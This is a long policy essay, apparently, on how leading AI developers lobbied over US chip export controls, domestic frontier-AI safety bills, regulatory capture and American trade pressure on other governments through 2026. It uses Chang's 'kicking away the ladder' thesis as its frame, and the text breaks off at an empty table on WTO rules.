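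OpenAI wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries but let more countries into the top one if they committed to what it called democratic AI. It also proposed that countries in the top group ban Huawei's AI chips and Chinese models that threatened users' privacy. This proposal went further than anything OpenAI said in the 2026 dispute over open-weight models. By May 2025 Sam Altman was telling senators that the aim should be to win the spread of AI rather than stop it. Google complained that the rule burdened American cloud companies too heavily and asked for controls that left more room for exports. Nvidia, which then made about 13% of its revenue in China, had called the rule misguided on the day the White House announced it.

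Curi (2026) reports in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that the split widened in 2026 over three bills that senators wanted to add to the annual defence law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences for sensitive chips before the Commerce Department could approve them. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to drop all three. Anthropic supports them and left the group in September.

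The group described its position as a broad consensus of its members, which is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would ask for on its own. Anthropic's position is much clearer. It has asked for these limits against the wishes of Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. This suggests that Anthropic means what it says about the danger, though it would also gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, because it competes with Moonshot and needs chips itself.

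It is harder to show that Anthropic got the November rule written. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and named no company. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule the fellow had seen that BIS did not write. There were other reasons for the rule. The House had already passed a bill on remote access, Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, and officials had been working on the rule for some time, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had wanted to keep.

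A meeting at the National Security Council would show that a company had access, but proving influence would require a passage of the company's own drafting in the final text, or an official who admits to changing a provision at its request. Chang's charge does not depend on proof of influence. The British manufacturers of 1815 only asked for free trade, and Parliament decided. Anthropic has publicly asked for rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, and it should be held accountable for that whether or not its requests changed policy.

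### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 within days of releasing it in July 2026 because it had too little computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). The shortage alone doesn't show that restrictions on chips held Moonshot back, since American companies run short too, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude in 2025.

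The November rule had a more direct effect. Within days, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If a Blackwell chip rents for $3 an hour, which is a guess, $150 million would rent about 5,700 of them for a year, or seventeen times the new limit.

Cornelißen, summarising reports by Reuters and The Information, writes that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, the gap between its top models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027. Z.AI's GLM-5.5, already late, could slip past the end of the year for the same reason. These predictions come from unnamed insiders, some of whom may want Washington to reconsider or investors to be patient.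 They fit what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024, that the company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips.

The controls probably slow the leading Chinese developers by some months per model, and by more as the leading clusters grow, but they have not kept Chinese developers from coming close to the frontier. The controls were also much looser than they looked when V3 and K3 were built, because Nvidia legally sold the H800s that trained V3 and Moonshot could legally rent chips abroad while it built K3.

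### China's own chips

A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China protects Chinese chipmakers much as a very high tariff would. Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia's chips and software, and had little reason to use Huawei's while they could buy Nvidia's. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, took in 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier.

The shortage of American chips led Chinese AI companies to buy Chinese chips in large numbers, which years of state money had not done. Beijing also contributed by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

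Protection only helps producers who can expand, and American policy makes it harder for Chinese chipmakers to do so. The October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch government has never let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, sell them to China. Huawei's chips therefore come from factories with older machines, which produce fewer usable chips at a higher cost. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems joins 384 and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system, but uses about four times the power. China is adding power stations fast enough to tolerate this, but the shortage of usable chips is harder to overcome.

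Nvidia has long argued that export controls mainly help Huawei. If that is true, open sales would hold Huawei back, and some officials have defended sales for that reason. When the administration let Nvidia's H20 chip back into China in July 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

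Supporters of selling chips to China hope the sales will discourage it from learning to make its own, much as Britain's free traders hoped cheap British goods would discourage foreigners from learning to make theirs. Friedrich List would have recognised the argument. In this respect, supporters of the sales are closer to the Britain of 1846 than opponents are. But China's government was free to tell its companies not to buy the chips, and it did.

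The benefit test also gives different answers for different companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek would be better off with American chips, while Huawei and Cambricon are probably better off without them. Whether China as a whole gains depends on how long its AI companies have to use worse chips before Chinese chips catch up. This is Bastable's question of whether the later gains outweigh the early losses.

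### Machines and mechanics

Britain tried something similar in the eighteenth century, as Chang describes in his 2002 book. A law of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled British workers for jobs abroad. Workers who ignored an official warning to come home within six months could lose their property and citizenship. In 1750 Parliament banned the export of tools for making wool and silk, and later added cotton and linen machinery and many other kinds of equipment. In 1825 it lifted the ban on skilled workers leaving, and in the early 1840s it lifted the last restrictions on exporting machines.

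Like the two British bans, the October 2022 rule covered skilled workers as well as equipment. Besides restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, it stopped American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and some American engineers and executives left their jobs in China as a result. The British machinery ban also worked through licences for its last two decades or so, with officials deciding case by case.

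As the historian A. E. Musson showed in 1972, Manchester's cotton manufacturers wanted free trade in nearly everything else but wanted to keep the ban on exporting machinery. They feared foreign competitors with the same equipment. The engineering firms that built the machines wanted to end the ban so they could sell to more customers. Anthropic, which uses chips, and Nvidia, which sells them, now disagree about chip exports in much the same way.

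Britain's bans were widely evaded. Samuel Slater memorized the design of Arkwright's spinning machinery, left for America in 1789, and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the early 1790s. William Cockerill built textile machines in what is now Belgium. Chips are smuggled too, but a smuggled chip is less useful to a country that wants to build its own industry. A good mechanic could take a spinning machine apart and build another, but nobody can make an H100 just by taking one apart. The ban on chipmaking equipment should therefore hold longer than Britain's bans did, and it matters more in the long run than the ban on chips.

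Chang treats the British bans as a leader's way of staying ahead, but does not use them as his example of kicking away the ladder. American chip controls are similar, since they withhold an input but leave Beijing free to support its own industry. No government gave chips to OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies could buy them freely as they grew.

Other American measures go beyond withholding American products. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That warning and OpenAI's suggestion that allied countries ban the same chips were both aimed at the customers of a follower's young industry. The MATCH Act would also restrict what Dutch and Japanese companies may sell. A follower that is refused chips can make its own, but it needs machines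 to make them and customers to buy them.

### The security case

The British bans had little to do with safety, since a spinning machine in Rouen threatened only Lancashire's business. AI models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, and officials fear that the models will also help people design biological weapons. A government that fears such uses has a reason to keep the technology from a military rival, even if it has no AI companies of its own to protect.

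Chips are the obvious thing to withhold because they are harder to transfer than ideas. A better training method can reach China in a published paper or an engineer's memory, but a cluster of 100,000 chips fills a building and needs its own power supply. The number of chips also limits how many copies of a model can run at once, which matters if those copies are searching for weaknesses in a country's power grid. A ban that covered only the Chinese army would achieve little, because Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work.

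Even a short lead can be useful. If American developers have a model that finds a new kind of flaw six months before anyone else's does, software companies have six months to repair it. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is well under a year, so losing a few months would remove much of the time for repairs. This argument is strong whatever Anthropic's motives.

How much safety the controls provide depends on how the leaders use the time. If they spend it racing each other, the controls give the companies a market but do little for public safety. Official statements don't limit the aim to safety either, and their wording fits commercial goals as well as military ones. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, and BIS still lists American leadership in strategic technology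 among its objectives.

The sales of H200s are harder to reconcile with the security argument. If the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, a 25% payment to the US Treasury does not make them safer. Lutnick's defence, that China is less of a threat to America when it depends on American chips, would be coherent if the government applied it consistently. But the government now allows some sales of H200s to China while requiring a licence for a Thai data centre that rents out 800 H100s to a Chinese company. One partial justification is that the government can count and tax chips that pass through the United States but knows much less about what happens in Thailand.

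### The American exemption

The security case is weakest for the licences that companies in Malaysia or Brazil now need, but there is evidence of a problem in most of the five countries. Moonshot's deal was in Indonesia, the White House says K3 relied on servers in Thailand, and Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia. Brazil is the least obvious choice, though TikTok has announced a large data centre there.

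Suppose a Brazilian company and Microsoft each want to install 5,000 B200s in São Paulo. The Brazilian company's supplier has to apply for a licence, which takes time, and officials can refuse it. Microsoft's supplier only has to file reports. A French or Japanese cloud company would be in the same position as the Brazilian one. BIS can defend the difference by arguing that American courts can reach an American company's managers and most of its assets, so it has more to lose by cheating. But the government could apply that reasoning to any foreign company that accepted inspections.

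This is an entry barrier in the ordinary sense, and it affects companies that pose no threat to anyone. It does less damage than the Diffusion Rule would have, because it sets no quota and covers five countries instead of about 120. Brazilians can also still rent chips from American companies in Brazil, which helps hospitals and universities but hurts anyone trying to build a Brazilian cloud business. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the exemption may change.

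## What developers ask of lawmakers at home

The chip rules mostly bind companies abroad. At home, the leading developers lobby over laws that would bind themselves and their American rivals. OpenAI asked for government licences in 2023. Most of the leading developers urged light regulation in 2025, but by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for limits on how capable their own models could become. People who apply Chang's argument to the developers often assume that they grew with state help and now urge light regulation on everyone, which only partly matches what they have asked for.

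### The record since 2023

| Date | Company | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Licences for the most powerful models | Stricter |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Against SB 1047, a California safety bill | Lighter |
| August 2024 | xAI | Elon Musk backs SB 1047 | Stricter |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, Google | Federal preemption of state AI laws | Lighter |
| June 2025 | Google, Meta | For a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Lighter |
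| June 2025 | Anthropic | Against the ban | Stricter |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | For SB 53, California's second attempt | Stricter |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory federal tests, preemption of state safety laws | Mixed |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Outside evaluation, power to block models | Stricter |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Leaked draft bill: blocking only through a court, preemption | Mixed |
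| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Waiting period for new models, power to block training | Stricter |
| November 30, 2026 | OpenAI | Shared limits on capability | Stricter |
| November 30, 2026 | Google | Demis Hassabis backs a global pact on human control | Stricter, without details |

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He wanted the agency to leave smaller companies and open-source developers alone. Two years later he told senators that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

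OpenAI's letter to the White House in March 2025 fits the later view. It offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government and asked for relief from state AI laws, at a time when hundreds of state bills were pending. Google asked that month for preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging senators to keep the ban, while Dario Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

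Meta has been the most consistent opponent of regulation. xAI's record is mixed. Musk backed SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed, but the company sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data.

By the summer of 2026, the companies' own staff were asking Washington for more. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a joint statement asking it to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. They signed as individuals, so Zhao's signature does not commit Meta to anything.

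### Lobbying and campaign money

Leading the Future, a campaign group founded in August 2025, wants a single national framework in place of state laws and raised about $125 million that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. OpenAI told its staff that the company itself would stay out of such groups. Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own groups, mainly on state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules.

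Spending on lobbyists is smaller. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million in 2024 alone.

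Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $20 million is an exception, and a lobbying total doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. But Steinhauser is right that most of the money is on that side, since Leading the Future alone raised six times what Anthropic gave.

### Two federal plans

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own framework eight days later. Both proposals would require developers of the most capable models (usually called frontier models) to test them for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The proposals differ most on what happens when a model does badly on these tests.

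Under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress would adopt the parts common to three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and then override those laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would evaluate each of the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

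Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that developers would be free of state laws before the federal system works. Congress can override state laws in a day, but agreed ways of measuring some of the dangers do not exist yet and could take years to develop. Khan also points out that CAISI would develop its tests together with the developers and rely partly on their measurements. This would give the developers lasting influence over what counts as dangerous.

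Anthropic's (2026) framework would require an independent evaluator to review each developer's risk reports and publish its opinion. It offers lawmakers several ways to stop a dangerous model, including fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Anthropic also said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and even then only narrowly.

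### The leaked draft

Anthropic then circulated a draft bill that did not meet the company's own condition. Politico published it on October 16. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how hard it would have been to block a model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The draft told the court to consider the harm an order might do to the developer and its users, but not the harm from leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could have certified themselves, although the June framework had proposed standards, possible licences and checks on their independence. The draft would also have overridden the three state laws.

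The court could act only against an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the threshold came from California law, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The numbers match those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks a developer must assess and disclose, and requires only that such a risk be foreseeable and material. A threat must be much closer to happening to count as imminent.

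Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that the company would rewrite the part on preemption. Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, because in June the administration had forced the company's two newest models off the market with little explanation. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself, and judging by the draft, that seems right. The draft was a step back from the standard Anthropic set in June.

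### How a rule can help the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot to gain organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. He also explained that an established industry may prefer an entry barrier to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it.

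Regulatory capture can therefore produce rules that are too strict for rivals or too weak for leading developers, and critics have accused Anthropic of seeking both.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a leader and its rivals all charge $10 per million tokens. A new rule adds $0.20 per million tokens to the leader's costs and $2 to everyone else's, and the rivals raise their price to $11. If the leader matches that price and keeps its customers, it earns $0.80 more per million tokens than before. The leader can gain this way without driving any rival out of business, as long as the price rises by more than its own costs do.

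A safety report costs the same however many customers a company has, so it does not work in quite this way. A fixed cost helps the leader mainly by discouraging rivals from entering or pushing out the weakest. Whether it can do that depends on their size. If complying with a law costs F a year and a company's revenue is R, the burden is F/R. With F at $5 million, which is only an illustration:

| Company | Yearly revenue | Share of revenue |
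|---|---|---|
| Small developer, covered | $50 million | 10% |
| Medium developer, covered | $500 million | 1% |
| Leading developer | $50 billion | 0.01% |
| Exempt developer | Any | 0 |

The dispute about capture depends entirely on who is exempt. Unless the small company is exempt, it bears a thousand times the leader's burden. If it is exempt, it pays nothing and the leader pays $5 million, so the law slightly favours the newcomer.

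### Where the thresholds fall

The thresholds in the proposals depend partly on money and partly on the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations.

| Rule | Training computation | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, full duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
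| OpenAI's blueprint | Not stated | Not stated |

The computing thresholds exempt fewer companies than they seem to. On H100 chips, 10²⁵ calculations would take 2.8 million chip-hours at full speed, or about 7 million at a more realistic 40% of full speed. If a chip-hour costs $3, which is a guess, that comes to $21 million, and reaching SB 53's threshold would cost $210 million. Plenty of start-ups can raise the smaller sum, so most of their protection comes from the money thresholds.

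Anthropic's framework covers only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A $5 million cost would be at most 1% of revenue for the first group and 0.5% of the research budget for the second. SB 53 is slightly harder on small companies in one respect, because any developer above its computing threshold has to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a start-up that Google controlled would get no exemption for low revenue.

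Companies just above a threshold are the most exposed. One with $510 million in revenue would bear the full cost while one with $490 million would bear none, though few companies would turn down customers to save 1% of revenue. The real cost could be much more than $5 million, because Anthropic's framework would also require a security programme to protect a model's weights from spies and dishonest staff, which could easily cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If the cost were $50 million, a company just over the threshold would pay 10% of its revenue, the same share as the small developer in the table above. Anthropic could soften this by phasing in the duties as a company grew, but its framework proposes only a yearly review of who is covered.

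OpenAI's blueprint promises not to burden start-ups, but it gives no number that would let anyone check the promise. Khan compares its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it tries to join the leaders. Khan criticises the deadline for CAISI's tests on safety grounds, but the deadline would help newcomers, because a leader can go on selling its last model while it waits for a test, whereas a start-up whose only product is awaiting a test has nothing to sell.

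### Sacks against Amodei

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Lonsdale has made a similar charge. Sacks repeated his in August 2026, when he said a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and again on November 30. In the latest version, quoted in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs that big laboratories with one family of models can absorb, but that they do not suit the many small custom models businesses now use.

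According to Kahn, Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leaders and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to the exemptions based on revenue and training spending. He also accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because strong models need so much computing.

The published thresholds support Amodei's position. A hospital that adapts a small model would have no obligations under SB 53 or Anthropic's framework. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is economically correct, but it applies to a law without exemptions, and Anthropic has not proposed such a law. A company that wanted to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them, though it might have to accept an exemption to get a bill passed.

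Sacks's argument is stronger on queues and mid-sized companies. The leading developers can also influence a regulator in ways that no threshold prevents, because they employ most of the people who know how to test these models, and the regulator will have to hire from them.

Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though its food-safety rules are easier for chains to follow. But the United States has only about five frontier developers, so a rule that discouraged two new ones would matter much more than a rule that discouraged two restaurants.

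### Open-weight developers

An exemption for small companies does not help a large company that gives its models away, such as Meta in its Llama years or Alibaba now. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator judges a model's risk with its safeguards taken into account. A company that sells access through its own servers can block questions about weapons and close accounts, but anyone who downloads a model's published weights can remove the safeguards. A model with published weights could therefore fail where an equally capable one sold through servers passes.

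That difference is fair if the model is dangerous, because the danger is greater. It would still push developers towards the closed business model that Anthropic uses. Amodei has said that he wants to leave room for open-weight models. A regulator could do so by first testing whether a model has any dangerous abilities, since the safeguards don't matter if it has none.

OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite problem. It relies on developers to report serious incidents, but a company that has published its weights cannot see what users do with them. Khan concludes that the blueprint in effect exempts open-weight models from this duty. Neither plan explains how Washington would make a Chinese developer comply. The obvious method, keeping its models off the American market if it refuses, would bring back the ban that Amodei called protectionist.

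### Asking for a slower race

Amodei's September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for developers to slow the rate at which their models improve. Altman agreed within hours and promised to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had still passed nothing when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind made their appeals on November 30.

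The most specific request came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, he proposed letting the government block training as well as releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, so that AI systems don't improve their successors faster than people can check them. He wanted federal law to be a floor, with states mostly free to go further, a clear change from the October draft.

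Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. The estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. Two months is between a fifth and a third of Chhabra's estimate of the American lead over China. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest the rule would be a real disadvantage to the leaders.

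Anthropic's voluntary steps burden it less. The company will try a 14-day waiting period, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland calculates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), written by Altman and Brockman, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as a way to keep people in control. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better. A newcomer could measure this cheaply. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI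 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A limit of this kind holds back only the companies that have reached it. A follower could keep improving until it caught up, so the limit would do the reverse of what List accused Britain of doing. The follower would then need safeguards as good as the leaders' to go further, and the leaders would have had longer to build them.

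Amodei wants the American slowdown to come with tighter chip controls, so that Anthropic would give up some of its lead while the US government slowed Chinese developers too. American start-ups would gain from the slowdown and lose nothing from the controls, but the Chinese developer Moonshot might gain nothing from the two together.

### The antitrust exemption

If the companies set the limits themselves, they have a legal problem, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Good intentions are a poor defence: in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

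Senators tried to give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, which included it for a time, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption matters only for limits that companies agree on among themselves, because a slowdown required by law would not need it. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, even if it would hurt their rivals, because the courts treat lobbying as a protected right.

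A private agreement among three leading developers to delay their models would probably help a start-up outside it, which could use the time to catch up. The danger is that, once allowed to meet, the three might also agree on prices or on refusing service to any customer that one of them suspected of distillation. An antitrust exemption limited to test results, incident reports and release dates would be much safer, especially if a government official attended the meetings. The Defense Production Act already does something similar by protecting companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises.

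### Who gets the same start

Besides research grants and tax breaks, the leading developers benefited at home from having no rules written specifically for them. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework would let some newcomers keep that freedom. In 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, it reportedly had $28 million in revenue and lost about $540 million, so it spent under $600 million. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI would therefore have passed the framework's computing threshold but neither of its money thresholds, and would have had no obligations under it.

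An exemption like this works much like infant-industry protection because it spares a company while it is small and ends when the company has grown. The protection is worth less than in 2022, since spending $600 million a year is no longer enough to be among the leaders. A newcomer today would have to comply long before it caught up, though by then it would be spending over $1 billion a year and could afford to comply.

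The licences Altman proposed look more like kicking away the ladder. He asked for them two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had built without one. His exemption for small companies would have let newcomers start, but they would have needed a licence to reach the level OpenAI had already reached. Lawmakers did not adopt his proposal, and within two years he opposed the idea.

The 2025 requests for lighter regulation don't fit Chang's pattern well, even though Britain also preached less government. Britain's advice would have taken tariffs away from countries trying to catch up with it, whereas federal preemption of state AI laws takes nothing from an American start-up. Preemption also gives start-ups little, at least where safety laws like SB 53 already exempt them from the main duties, and most of the savings would go to the companies those laws cover. The companies were asking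 to keep their own freedom, and Google and Meta were asking for rules that any rival could also benefit from.

A short clause in Anthropic's June framework comes closer to Chang's complaint. It would create channels for covered developers to report distillation "attacks" to the government and to one another. That is a reasonable response to stolen accounts. But the framework leaves unclear whether a start-up that pays for Claude's answers and trains on them in breach of Anthropic's terms would count as an attacker. If so, Anthropic could report the start-up to a federal agency and to every other leading developer the start-up might want to buy from.

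## Pressure on other governments and what they can still do

In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He was urging other countries to drop rules that fall mainly on American firms, much as Britain, in List's account, urged them to drop their tariffs. Of everything the leaders ask for, this demand is closest to the advice that Chang describes rich countries giving poor ones. Washington has backed it with tariffs, trade agreements and export licences.

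### Taxes and data

A digital services tax applies to the revenue that large online platforms earn from a country's users, whether or not they make a profit. Britain's takes 2% of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It exempts groups that earn less than £500 million worldwide or £25 million in Britain, according to a July 2026 briefing by the House of Lords Library. Most companies that pay such taxes are American, and the US government calls the taxes discriminatory.

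Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax on June 27, 2025. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. That August he threatened extra tariffs and limits on purchases of American chips for countries that kept digital taxes or similar rules. In April 2026 he reportedly threatened Britain with a "big tariff".

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that Britain has kept its digital services tax. This may have contributed to Washington's decision in December 2025 to suspend a technology agreement that included promises of £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. The House of Lords Library lists the tax and Britain's online safety law among the reported reasons why talks have stalled. The tax raised £808 million in 2024–25, and two years at that rate would cover the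 £1.6 billion that Britain says it is investing in its own AI industry.

Washington also opposes data-localisation rules, which require companies to store data in the country where they collected it. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the State Department had told its diplomats to lobby against such laws. Indonesia had created tariff categories for software and other digital products, and promised in a July 2025 trade deal to remove them.

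The developers asked for some of this. In a March 2025 letter, OpenAI urged the White House to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms, a request mainly about copyright. Google asked the government to push back against foreign barriers to American exports. Mark Zuckerberg had said in January that Meta would work with Trump against governments that were "going after American companies". Anthropic's submission to the White House focused on chips, security and energy.

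The threats lost some of their force in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for most of his tariffs did not authorise them. He can still use older trade laws, but these require an investigation or limit the size or duration of a tariff.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with separate duties for companies that sell general-purpose models. In April 2025 the US mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission to oppose a draft code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. The Commission published the final code in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the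 code went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. EU governments and the European Parliament later agreed to a delay. Five days after the proposal, Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that Washington could lower its 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU loosened its digital rules.

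American pressure was not the only reason for the delay. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

Pressure on the EU to loosen its AI Act is hard to call kicking away the ladder. The leading American developers grew without such rules, and a looser Act gives Mistral the same freedom. Europeans may lose some protection from harm, which is a serious objection but different from Chang's.

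The charge of kicking away the ladder better fits a US threat from December 2025. After the EU fined X €120 million, the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the American market. The list included Mistral, which had no part in the fine.

### Selling the whole package

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The US government can help with loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and diplomatic support. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. OpenAI had already begun offering governments its own package, OpenAI for Countries, in May.

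At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that real sovereignty in AI means owning and using the best technology. This resembles Adam Smith's advice to the Americans to stay in farming and buy British manufactures. It may be good advice for many countries, since a hospital in Kenya gains more from a good model today than from a Kenyan model in ten years. Governments are free to reject the advice, but rejecting it becomes harder when something else depends on their following it.

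In an August 2025 joint statement that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, though European data centres would have bought many of them anyway. The United Arab Emirates conceded more, agreeing in May 2025 to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home with American chips. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) calls such deals "compute-bundled diplomacy" and says that a country that joins gets chips now, but its later supply depends on staying aligned with American foreign policy.

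### What trade rules forbid

Chang's complaint about the WTO is weaker for AI than for cars or steel, because the WTO's subsidies agreement covers only goods. It bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic parts. Other subsidies to particular industries are legal, though a member whose producers suffer can put an extra duty on the imports or bring a case. Members agreed in the 1990s to negotiate about subsidies for services, which include cloud computing and access to a chatbot, but they have never finished. A country that has promised equal treatment to foreign service suppliers may have to let them apply for the same money, unless it reserved the right not to.

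| Policy | Position under WTO rules |
|---|---|
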